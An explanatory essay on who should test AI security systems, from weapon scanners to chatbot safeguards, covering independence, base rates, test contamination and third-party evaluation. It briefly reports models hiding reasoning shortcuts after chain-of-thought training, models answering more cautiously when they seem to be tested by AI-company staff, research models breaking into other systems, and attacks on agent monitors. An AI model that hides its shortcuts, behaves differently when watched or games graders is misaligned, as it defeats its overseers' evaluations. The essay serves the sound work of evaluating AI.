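# Testing AI security systems: developers, independent bodies and operators

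## AI security systems and the parties who can test them

An AI security system is software that looks for threats among a much larger number of harmless people, objects or messages and raises an alarm when it seems to find one. Some systems analyze data from physical sensors, such as cameras, microphones or X-ray machines, while others analyze computer logs or text. Airports, schools, stadiums, police forces and network security teams buy them, mostly from private companies. *AI in Airport Security* (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026), a guidebook for airport managers, covers face recognition, gunshot detection and an automated detector of prohibited items that airports use to screen their own workers.

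A buyer cannot judge an AI security system by looking at it. A scanner that misses knives behaves like one that catches them until somebody carries a knife through, and on most days in most places nobody does. The buyer therefore has to rely on test results, and the people who could produce them differ in what they know and in what they stand to gain or lose from the results.

### From signal to alarm

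Weapon scanners are the easiest case to follow. The Express scanner, made by the Massachusetts company Evolv, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry, as Ferguson (2024) explained in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against the company. At Disney World, visitors walk between two towers at a normal pace, according to AllEars' *Security Screener Company Used by Disney Is Under Scrutiny From Federal Government* (2024). Software then reduces the measurements to one judgement. Systems of this kind generally score how closely an object resembles a weapon, and the alarm goes off when the score passes a set value, the threshold. A guard then takes the visitor aside and searches for the object, which may be a pistol or a laptop.

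A network intrusion detector does the same without hardware at the gate, using the records that computers keep of what their users do. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes two ways of analyzing these records. Signature detection compares them with patterns of known attacks. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a given user or machine and flags departures from it. It can therefore catch attacks nobody has seen before, but a patient attacker may also train it to treat his activities as normal. The alarm goes to a security officer, who decides whether to investigate.

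Safeguards on language models work on text alone. A company that offers a chatbot can place a second, usually smaller, model in front of it to read each request and estimate how likely it is that the user wants help with something like making a nerve agent. The system refuses requests that score above a threshold or sends them to a reviewer. Much of this response is automatic, and a false alarm denies a chemistry student an answer, whereas at a school gate it would take up two minutes of a guard's time.

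Somebody has to choose the threshold. Lowering it, which vendors tend to call raising the sensitivity, catches more threats but also stops more harmless people. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 an Evolv scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate went to 50%.

The people who respond to a security system's alarms deserve as much attention as the machine. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) covers the CTX-5000, a baggage scanner that highlights a suspect area on a screen and leaves a person to clear the bag or hold it. Even a screener who is certain that the highlighted object is harmless must search the rest of the image, because a bomber could pack an obvious false alarm to distract from a smaller real device. At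 the time, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified only the machine. The council found that machine and screener together sometimes performed well below the machine alone, and it advised treating laboratory performance as an upper bound. Staff can also cost more than the equipment. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* put the Granite School District's costs at $280,000 for a four-year lease of Evolv scanners and $250,000 a year for the staff who run them, which makes the staff more than three times as expensive as the equipment over four years.

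### Developer, operator, independent tester, regulator

The developer builds the system and usually sells it. The operator, such as a school district, an airport or a network security team, runs it in its own setting. An independent tester neither builds nor uses the system and is free of undue influence from those who do. A regulator can make testing a condition of sale or use and sometimes appoints the testers, though who has the legal duty to check is a separate question.

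An older FAA protocol for airport explosives detectors, which the National Academies published, assigns roles to most of these parties. The manufacturer tests first, using the FAA's procedures and criteria as far as possible, and in most cases the FAA reviews those results before accepting the machine for testing. The FAA then appoints a test director and a team of experts, including an independent observer who comments on the adequacy of the plan and on possible sources of bias. Before the test, the manufacturer may examine the sets of bags to calibrate the machine and set its threshold. It does not learn how often explosives will appear or where in the bags they will be, and it may not change the settings once the test has begun. The airport, which will use the machine, contributes at most a site and its passengers' luggage.

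The standard vocabulary for sorting such arrangements comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), also known as ISO/IEC 17000, which the two main international standards bodies issued jointly. It classifies an assessment by the interest of whoever performs it:

- First-party assessment is the work of the person or organisation that provides the thing under assessment. Designers, owners, investors and advertisers all count.
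- Second-party assessment is the work of someone with a "user interest" in it, such as a purchaser, a user or a body that represents them.
- Third-party assessment is the work of someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest either.

Under the ISO/IEC wording, a developer's own trials are first-party testing, and an operator's are second-party testing because the operator has a user interest. A school district that sends staff through its new scanner with dummy pistols in their bags has this interest, however careful the trial. Operators sometimes describe their trials as independent, and they are independent of the developer. But an operator may already have announced the purchase, or may need the queue at the gate to keep moving.

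In this scheme, the type of assessment depends on who controls the work, even when another organisation carries it out. If a developer hires an outside consultancy and controls its work, that is first-party assessment, and a laboratory working under an operator's control is doing second-party assessment. ISO/IEC also give regulators that protect consumers as an example of organisations representing user interest, which puts them in the second-party group. Some bodies are hard to classify. The National Safe Skies Alliance, an FAA-funded non-profit, evaluates security equipment at American airports and describes its evaluations as independent and impartial. It neither makes nor operates the equipment, which suggests that it is a third party. However, its core services help airports make decisions, so one could argue from the same definitions that it represents the users.

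### Verification and validation

Any kind of tester may carry out verification or validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need in the conditions where they use it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) maintains a standard on both, IEEE 1012. In an earlier edition, IEEE (2005), verification covers conformity to requirements, while validation covers whether the product will "solve the right problem" and satisfy its intended use. The current edition, IEEE (2024), keeps that division and applies it to hardware and whole systems as well as software.

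A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose a specification requires a scanner to detect nine out of ten test pistols on adults who walk through one at a time with empty bags. A scanner could meet that requirement and still be a poor buy for a school, where pupils arrive in crowds with metal-ringed binders and the most likely weapon is a knife. The FTC made a similar allegation about Evolv's scanners, which it said flagged laptops, binders and water bottles in schools. Verification would find no fault with the scanner if the specification didn't mention binders or knives, but validation with schoolbags would.

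"Verification" and "validation" don't mean quite the same thing in every field. ISO/IEC define verification as confirming that a claim is true, with reference to past events and results, and validation as confirming that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use. A certificate marked "validated" may therefore mean less than an engineer would assume, so it helps for a buyer to ask which intended use the testers had in mind.

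### The parts of independence

Software engineers who check safety-critical code have long divided a tester's independence into three parts, which IEEE set out as technical, managerial and financial. Technical independence means that the testers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools or at least check any they share with the developer. Managerial independence means that they belong to a separate organisation, choose what to test, how and when, and can report findings without the developer's prior approval. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls their budget, so the developer cannot block an unwelcome test by withholding funds.

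A tester can be independent in one respect but not in others. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) described a safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that reported directly to the center's director. The Shuttle program's managers had no authority over the office, so it was managerially independent. But the Shuttle program's office provided part of the money for its checking, and the council concluded that it was not financially independent. A tester can also have financial independence without managerial independence, as when a large contractor sets aside a protected budget for an outside firm to check its software but has that firm report to the managers responsible for delivering on time.

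IEEE grade five common arrangements by how much of each part survives:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate firm that reports to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
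| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably people who did not build the product | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working alongside the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Experts disagree about whether the modified arrangement is financially independent. IEEE rates it as fully so because the checkers have a separate budget. The National Research Council, describing much the same arrangement a decade earlier, pointed out that the checkers got their direction and funding from the same organisation as the developers. A separate budget may not make the checkers independent if the same organisation funds both groups. NASA's current rules raise the same question. *SWE-141*, which applies to the agency's largest and riskiest projects, requires the checking organisation to be independent in all three ways, but a qualifying project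 that gets no central funding must pay for the checking itself or obtain a waiver.

Air Force officials told the National Research Council that outside checkers found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but that their findings took longer to reach developers the further the checkers were from the daily work. Internal checkers know the product and can start at once, but they are prone to share the assumptions that led developers to miss an error.

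These distinctions apply to AI with little change. An outside laboratory that tests a face recognition system on photographs supplied by the developer has weak technical independence, even if it has its own staff and budget. In the Evolv case, managerial independence was in dispute. According to Ferguson, the FTC alleged that the company had helped design the experiment it later advertised as the work of a "fully independent third party".

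### Detection rates, false alarm rates and rare threats

Two rates describe how well a detector separates threats from everything else. The detection rate is the share of real threats that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. A tester measures both by presenting the system with cases that the tester already knows to be threats or harmless. Both rates change with the alarm threshold, and a scanner that stops everyone detects 100% of threats, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

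What a guard wants to know is something else again, namely how likely it is that this alarm, now, is real. That depends on a third quantity, the base rate, or how common threats are among the people who pass. Take a venue with 10,000 visitors, of whom 2 are armed, and a scanner with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The scanner will on average catch 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 of the armed visitors. It will also stop 9,998 × 0.05, or about 500, of the others. Of some 502 alarms fewer than 2 are real, which is about 1 in 279. In general form, this is Bayes' theorem:

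share of alarms that are real = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

When threats are this rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% adds only 0.2 true alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.018%. The 50% false alarm rate reported in the press for the school with the stabbing almost certainly means that the scanner stopped half of the harmless pupils. If it meant that half of the alarms were false, the other half would have been for real weapons, far more than a school is likely to have.

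A single "accuracy" figure shows none of this. The scanner in the example gives the right answer for 1.8 armed visitors and about 9,498 unarmed ones, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. An unplugged scanner would be 99.98% accurate, because it never raises an alarm and so is right about all 9,998 unarmed visitors.

Axelsson worked through the same problem for computer networks, with less favourable numbers. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that leave ten records each, so that 1 record in 50,000 relates to an attack. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine. Axelsson's figures are assumptions and modern networks are far bigger, but he expected the ratio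 to worsen as computers produced more data. He also thought that staff would soon learn to ignore a device that is nearly always wrong. He cited a 1948 source for the advice that a burglar should go in during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

The base rate depends on where the system runs. If 200 of the 10,000 visitors were armed, the same scanner at the same setting would be right in more than a quarter of its alarms. The false alarm rate is also partly local because it depends on what people carry. According to the FAA protocol published by the National Academies, tourists pack differently from business travellers, and luggage changes with the season. The protocol also notes that no test site offers everything. A dedicated site can use live explosives but needs bags made up for the test, while an airport has real bags but testers there must usually use imitation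 explosives. The developer can most easily supply the curve of detection against false alarms at every threshold.

A developer, an outside laboratory and an operator may honestly report different figures for the same scanner. If they do, someone has to decide whose results should determine whether the system is used.

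## The case for leaving validation to the developer

Many people argue that a developer should be the main tester of its own security system, though hardly anyone argues that it should be the only one. Some laws already accept a developer's own assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. BSA (2025), a software lobby group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the network security company Palo Alto Networks, opposed a California bill on AI auditors and recommended that developers assess the risks of their own products. It wanted companies that use AI to do the same, so it does not leave everything to the developer. Both groups have language models and business software in mind, but most of their reasons apply equally to a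 weapon scanner.

### What the developer knows

A developer knows what is in its training data and therefore what is missing. Suppose a company trained its scanner on 3,000 scans of pistols and only 40 of kitchen knives. Its engineers would know to test knives first, whereas an outside laboratory would have to discover the weakness by trial and error. When the scanner misses a knife, the engineers can also trace the miss to the sensor, the software or a recent update, so they can judge whether it is likely to happen again.

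Campaigners for outside testing accept much of this. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, grants that companies' own teams have a lot of expertise and deeper access than outsiders. Operators are even worse placed, because testing an AI tool properly takes data, logs and access to the model. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), companies that deploy other people's AI rarely have the developer information they would need to test it in their own setting.

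Some faults leave no trace in the product. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed that a Google training run had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, and that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to a passage of Google's safety report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the run was small and did not feed into any production model. An outsider testing Google's products would therefore not have seen the error.

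However, a developer that has the records may not check them in time. Anthropic made the same kind of mistake more than once, as the AI safety organisation Redwood Research complained in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or "chain of thought", is the model's written reasoning). The error affected 8% of the training episodes for three of Anthropic's models. Redwood added that it did not consider these incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work. OpenAI built a tool to scan its past training runs, found a similar error, and argued that the damage was probably slight. Only OpenAI could have found the error, but once it had published the evidence, Redwood could check its argument, which it did in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

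The developer's advantage also comes partly from its control over access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that many rigorous audits require more than sending in questions and reading the answers. A developer that keeps outsiders away from a model's internals can hardly cite their ignorance as a reason to trust its own tests.

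Some developers respond by giving outsiders access. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported on one such offer, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, described the terms. The evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish what they found. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Even on these terms, the developer would keep some of its advantage, because much of what its employees know is not written down. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors most need access to people.

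### What the developer cannot hand over

The most useful result of testing a weapon scanner is a list of the weapons it misses, and that list would be just as useful to an attacker. Tests of a chatbot's safeguards pose the same problem, since they may contain detailed questions about nerve agents and notes on what a dangerous answer would contain. Test data also becomes less useful if rival developers get it, because they may train their models on the questions, deliberately or not, and the test would then measure what the models have memorized.

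The Frontier Model Forum adds that an outsider who wants to reproduce a developer's result needs a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. It says perfect reproduction may be impossible if disclosing the method would reveal dangerous information, or if the method depends on trade secrets or equipment that the company cannot safely share.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, agree that many details should stay confidential but deny that this rules out outside testing. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, whom they pay to break into their networks. An AI company could let a few members of an audit team come to its premises to read the most sensitive material, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Aviation has gone further for decades, with government-appointed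 teams testing baggage scanners on live explosives.

Outsiders sometimes have secret information that the developer lacks. A government is likely to know more than a scanner company about the bombs terrorists are trying to build, and the Frontier Model Forum itself says outside assessors may be particularly helpful in classified or highly specialised areas, where the developer may lack data or expertise.

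Developers answer that each additional recipient of sensitive material could leak it. The Forum wants assessors to prove they can protect such material before they receive any, and to receive only the minimum they need. Those are reasonable conditions for a test involving nerve agents. They limit how many outsiders can test a system and where they can do it, but they don't justify excluding outsiders altogether.

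### Fast software and scarce testers

If a scanner company updates its software every month and an outside laboratory needs three months for a full test, customers will be running version 4 by the time the laboratory reports on version 1. The developer can test every version before releasing it. BSA makes a related point about AI and cybersecurity, saying that fast-changing technology and threats can make traditional compliance approaches ineffective.

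Brundage and colleagues concede that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, look again after major releases or serious incidents, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. *FLARE-AI* (2026) goes further and counts speed as an advantage of outside testing, because external researchers can respond quickly to new problems.

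Both sides have a point, but about different kinds of testing. Thousands of curious users may well find a new way round a chatbot's safeguards within hours of its release, sooner than a small in-house team would. But those users will not rerun 10,000 standard tests every time an engineer changes a line of code. The developer is the obvious choice for that routine work, though an auditor could still check occasionally that it gets done.

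Skilled outsiders are also hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. It adds that few people combine testing skill with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. Chiodo thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role, because auditors can't assess a job that none of them understands. BSA complains that AI auditing lacks comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and resources. "In order to audit something, you need to have a standard," its senior vice president Aaron Cooper told Politico, as Ng (2024) reported in *BSA Calls for Congress To Follow Globally Interoperable Standards When Developing Legislation*.

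One answer is that auditors are scarce because few companies have had to hire them. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a body to audit the auditors, and expect demand to follow if governments require audits in their purchasing rules. Developers' own teams have gaps too. Longpre estimates that general-purpose AI systems reach about a billion people in dozens of languages, and doubts that any company has testers fluent in all those languages.

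BSA replied that there was no guarantee the auditing profession would be ready by 2027, when the California bill was due to take effect. A law that requires audits before there are competent auditors may produce many worthless certificates. This argument is strong when applied to the safeguards on language models, where testing methods are only a few years old, but much weaker for baggage scanners, which specialist laboratories have been testing since the last century.

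### Reputation, lawsuits and the price of a compulsory test

Companies that sell bad security products should lose customers and face lawsuits. If that happens, developers have a strong reason to test honestly without anyone forcing them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a version of this argument when he describes the company's strategy of getting AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

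For detectors of rare threats, though, customers notice false alarms but usually not missed threats. If the venue with 2 armed visitors among 10,000 had such a crowd every day, its staff would deal with about 500 false alarms daily, while the scanner would miss one armed visitor every five days on average. Nobody would find out unless that visitor used the weapon. Almost all complaints will therefore be about false alarms, and a company that listens to its customers will be tempted to raise the alarm threshold, which would make the scanner miss more weapons. Lawsuits come only after somebody has been hurt, and it may then be unclear whether the developer or the operator is to blame.

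Brundage and colleagues describe a further problem, adverse selection. A careful developer pays for extensive safety work, a careless one makes similar claims for less money, and customers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay the careful one more. Amodei himself warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees but points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and questions whether the industry should police itself. By November, Amodei was proposing legislation that would include outside testing (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), so at least one leading developer does not think reputation is enough.

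Developers can fairly say that reputation works better in some markets than in others. Network intrusions often come to light eventually, and a customer can then check the logs to see whether the detector raised an alarm. A school has no comparable record of the knives its scanner missed.

Compulsory outside tests also burden small companies more than large ones. A $300,000 test would cost a company with $1 billion in annual revenue 0.03% of that revenue, and a start-up with $3 million 10%. The start-up may also run out of money while waiting for a laboratory slot. Large companies that call for mandatory testing therefore invite suspicion that they want to keep out competitors. Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture".

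Independent testing does cost money, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some of the cost will remain however efficient audits become. They are more worried about voluntary testing, under which responsible companies pay and their rivals don't. Leaving validation to developers is also probably no better for small companies. Buyers who rely on reputation favour established firms, so an unknown company with a better scanner needs somebody credible to confirm that it is better. Developers would reply, as BSA does, that a certificate means little without an agreed standard. A law could exempt small firms from testing or subsidise it for them. A subsidy seems better, since buyers know least about small, new firms.

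### How developers test, and how honest teams overrate their products

None of the arguments so far assumes that developers cheat. An honest team can still arrive at a figure that is too high, and this can happen at any stage of the usual process.

The work begins with requirements, a written list of what the system must detect, where, and how reliably. For frontier models, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes repeated threat modelling, in which developers identify and try to quantify possible threats, usually with help from specialists. Anything the team leaves off the list, such as knives, will probably be missing from the data and the tests too, so the detection rate will look excellent even if the system misses it.

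Next the team collects data. For a weapon scanner, a dozen employees might walk through a prototype several hundred times, with and without dummy weapons. Employees do as they are told and carry what the engineers thought to put in their bags, so the harmless cases are likely to be easier to classify than those at a school gate, and the false alarm rate will look too low.

The engineers then divide the data into three parts. The system learns from the training data. The engineers use the tuning data to compare versions and adjust settings. (Machine-learning engineers usually call it the "validation set", although it has little to do with validating that a system is fit for use.) The test data should stay untouched until the end. Splitting the data at random can make the test unreliable. If the team scanned the same dummy pistol 50 times and shuffled the scans, some would land in the training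 data and others in the test data, and the system could score well by recognising that particular pistol. It is safer to keep all the scans of one object or person in the same part. Network records are better split by date, so that the detector does not learn from attacks that came after the ones in its test. Published test questions may also be in a language model's training data, which includes much of the internet.

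The team uses the tuning data to set the threshold, for example at the score that 5% of harmless cases exceed. Suppose the final test then shows that the scanner missed two pistols with scores just under the threshold. A conscientious engineer might well lower the threshold slightly to catch both. But those two pistols would then have helped to set the threshold, so the improved detection rate would no longer be a fair prediction of how well the scanner will detect new pistols.

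The held-out test, on the untouched data, can settle the matter only if the team uses it once. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a detector, each of which would catch exactly 90% of threats in the long run, and tries them all on the same 100 test threats. Some will score higher than others by luck. If the versions make their errors independently, the best will catch about 95 threats on average, and the chance that at least one catches 95 or more is about 70%, compared with about 6% for a single version. The team could pick the winner and report a detection rate of 95% without any dishonesty, but the product would miss 1 threat in 10 in the long run, twice as many as the reported rate implies.

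Real versions of a product are similar and tend to miss the same objects, so the effect is usually smaller than this. A larger test also reduces the effect. With 1,000 threats, the best of the 20 versions would score just under 92% on average. The surest remedy is to test the chosen version on data that wasn't used to choose it, where it should score about 90%.

A test can also have flaws that fresh data will not fix. The Frontier Model Forum reports that when outsiders rerun developers' tests, they often find programming mistakes, biased scoring or results that change with small differences in wording. It also warns that a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real network.

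After the standard test, developers run stress tests and red-teaming exercises, in which employees try to defeat their own product. They might wrap a knife in foil, send a crowd through the scanner at once, or disguise a request for a poison as a chemistry exercise. These tests are valuable, but people tend to try the attacks they have already thought to defend against. According to the Frontier Model Forum, safeguards that block a direct request may fail against an indirect one, even expert teams can miss new methods of attack, and the most dangerous methods may be discovered only after release.

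Language models may behave differently for a developer's employees than for the public. Krywko reported that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models identical tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. A company's own testers could therefore overestimate its safeguards.

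Before each new release, the team reruns its tests to check that nothing has got worse. The developer's speed matters most at this stage, but repeated use makes the test set less reliable. Engineers keep the changes that raise the score and drop those that lower it, so after a few dozen releases they have fitted the product to the test set without training on it. The threats in the set may be several years old by then. Adding new cases and retiring old ones helps, but it makes the scores of successive versions harder to compare.

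Finally, the developer publishes a report, often called a system card for frontier models, which can be very detailed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the threats its testers considered, how they tried to draw out the model's full abilities, how well the safeguards resist attack and what external testers did. But *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reporting scored close to zero on privacy, labour and environmental effects. Its interviewees blamed a shortage of good tests and research staff, and a reluctance to draw attention to risks.

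Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei has admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Omissions can matter even when nobody means to mislead. A buyer who reads that a scanner detects 95% of weapons would want to know whether the team tested one version or picked the best of twenty, and an engineer may not have thought to write that down.

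## The case for testing by an independent body

Even an honest developer can test twenty versions of a scanner and report only the best score. Supporters of independent testing hope that a separate body will start from different assumptions, put rival products through the same test, and persuade people who would not take the seller's word. Some sellers agree. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives similar reasons for inviting outside testers: to check the company's claims, protect against blind spots and build trust.

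Outsiders can find weaknesses that a developer has missed. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Anthropic has many more people who understand those systems, so METR probably helped more by bringing a fresh perspective than by adding labour. But an independent laboratory may well overlook the same weaknesses as the developer if its staff trained in the same departments as the developer's engineers.

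People also seem to listen to outsiders. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions that an outside report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development alarmed people in the field and led some to call for new regulation. Without outsiders, people have to take even a company's own admissions on trust. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits AI companies with disclosing that their research models had broken into other organisations' systems, but points out that nobody else could have discovered or verified what happened.

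### Secret test data and the same threats for everyone

An independent laboratory's most important asset is test data that developers never see, often called sequestered data. It matters most for testing products that learn from examples. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 language models. It also describes how a leading AI company tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. The company did not run Chatbot Arena, so even an outside test can overstate a product's performance if the developer may enter as often as it likes and choose which result to publish.

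The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has tested face recognition since 2000, guards against both problems. In its current programme, a developer sends NIST compiled software, which is hard to turn back into readable source code. NIST runs the software on its own computers against visa photographs, police mugshots and other images that the developer never receives. NIST does not charge developers, limits how often they may submit a new version, and publishes the results with the developers' names.

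Independent testing also addresses the differences in thresholds that make developers' own figures so hard to compare. In some of its tests, NIST sets each product's threshold so that the product wrongly matches about one pair of strangers in a million, then counts how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Developers who choose their own thresholds could each advertise whichever of the two error rates looks better.

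Testing every product on the same threats makes a small test more informative. Suppose scanner A detects 184 of 200 weapons and scanner B detects 176 of a different 200. Two equally good scanners would differ by at least that much, in either direction, nearly one time in five. Now suppose both scanners faced the same 200 weapons, and B missed the 16 that A missed plus another 8. Their results differ only on those 8 weapons, and A did better on all of them. If the scanners were equally good, the chance that the same one would do better on all 8 is 1 in 128.

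Testing many products on the same data can also show whether a fault is avoidable. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others, while a few showed much smaller differences. A developer testing only its own product could have found the fault, but might have concluded that every product had it.

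NIST's face recognition tests use stored photographs. They do not cover a badly placed camera at a station entrance or an officer's decision about what to do with a match, and they do not measure police forces' results with face recognition. Buyers can use the tests to decide which software to consider, but not to determine how well the whole system will work.

Aviation security has the strictest arrangement. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Congress passed a law in 1990 requiring the Federal Aviation Administration to certify explosives detection systems. The Transportation Security Administration later took over this job. A government laboratory near Atlantic City tests the machines on real explosives. To pass, a machine has to detect enough of each kind of explosive, raise few false alarms and process bags quickly enough.

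The government keeps the exact requirements secret, which helps keep them from attackers but makes the results less useful for comparison. The public can find out that two machines passed, but not which passed by a wider margin.

A manufacturer that changes its detection software must have the machine tested again or sell one that the certificate no longer describes. The delay from retesting is tolerable for a baggage scanner that an airport will keep for ten years, but it would be much harder to accept for a network intrusion detector, which may need new rules within hours of a new attack.

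Cost is a weaker objection when there are many buyers. If 500 school districts each spent $20,000 testing the same scanner, they would spend $10 million in total, and most would learn much the same thing. A single laboratory could run a far more thorough test for a tenth of that. The districts could start with the laboratory's results and would then need to test only what is different about their own schools, such as the entrances and schoolbags.

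### Public tests of security software, and vendors who stay away

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a public catalogue, called ATT&CK, of the techniques hackers use. Since 2018 it has tested security software against those techniques. Vendors install their products on a network that MITRE controls, and a MITRE team then imitates a known group of hackers step by step, for example by stealing a password and then using it to reach another machine. MITRE publishes what each product detected at each step but does not rank the products.

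Vendors do that themselves. After each round, several usually advertise perfect or near-perfect results, each counting the steps in the way that suits it. Buyers can check these claims against the published data if they have the time and skill. The test is also less secret than NIST's, because MITRE has usually told vendors in advance which groups or kinds of attack it would imitate. The vendors' own experts run the products during the test, so a company with two people on its night shift should expect worse results.

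The programme depends on vendors choosing to take part. In 2025 Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew, saying they wanted to concentrate on their own products and security work. All three had used earlier results in their advertising. MITRE published the round's results in December 2025 with 11 vendors, down from 19 the year before. The 11 included CrowdStrike, another of the biggest vendors.

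When a vendor withdraws from a test, buyers can't easily tell why. The vendor may have expected a bad result, or it may have decided that a test in which everyone claims 100% was no longer worth months of its engineers' time. Buyers may suspect that a vendor leaving alone expected a bad result, but withdrawal starts to look normal when three large vendors leave in the same year. The remaining results also become less representative, since vendors that expect to do well have more reason to stay.

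Testers can try to test a product without the vendor's consent by buying it like any other customer. In 2017, CrowdStrike sued to stop NSS Labs, a commercial testing company, from publishing test results for its software. The judge refused to block publication, and NSS published the results. Two years later, as part of a settlement, NSS retracted them and acknowledged that it had not configured the product properly. Vendors can fairly cite this case as a reason to involve them in testing. It also shows that testers who work without the vendor's cooperation need to be able to pay for lawyers.

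The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and testers, has a compromise standard. It asks testers to announce a plan in advance, tell vendors they will be included, and let them check the configuration and comment on the results, but it does not let a vendor veto the test. This seems fairer to buyers than a purely voluntary scheme, provided testers can get the product. They usually can with antivirus software, but a company that sells weapon scanners on four-year leases can decline to supply one.

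### What outsiders do for frontier developers

Developers of frontier models often report that third parties have assessed their work, which can mean several things. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions:

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own assessment. The outsider may rerun some tests, review whether they measure what the developer says they measure, or examine the whole argument from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe.
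- **Robustness** means examining the same safety claims by different methods, which the outsider chooses. This includes trying to break through the safeguards as an attacker would.
- **Supplementation** means lending the developer expertise or extra hands, for example by designing a test in a specialised field.

If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill, an outsider can usefully rerun those tests. Reviewing the developer's argument can also expose mistakes, such as treating a failure to find evidence of danger as evidence that the model is safe. But an outsider who stays within the developer's framework is likely to use the developer's list of threats and miss any that the list omits.

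Only robustness testing provides the different assumptions that advocates of independent testing want. Supplementation may not count as third-party assessment under the ISO/IEC definition if the developer controls the work. A buyer who reads that "external experts" tested a chatbot's safeguards should find out which of the three jobs they did.

Language models also have common tests, much like NIST's for face recognition. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, which checks how models respond to requests involving hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that the models in the first release had not been exposed to the prompts in advance and had no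 access to the model that graded their answers. With such access, a developer could train its own model to produce answers that the grading model scores highly.

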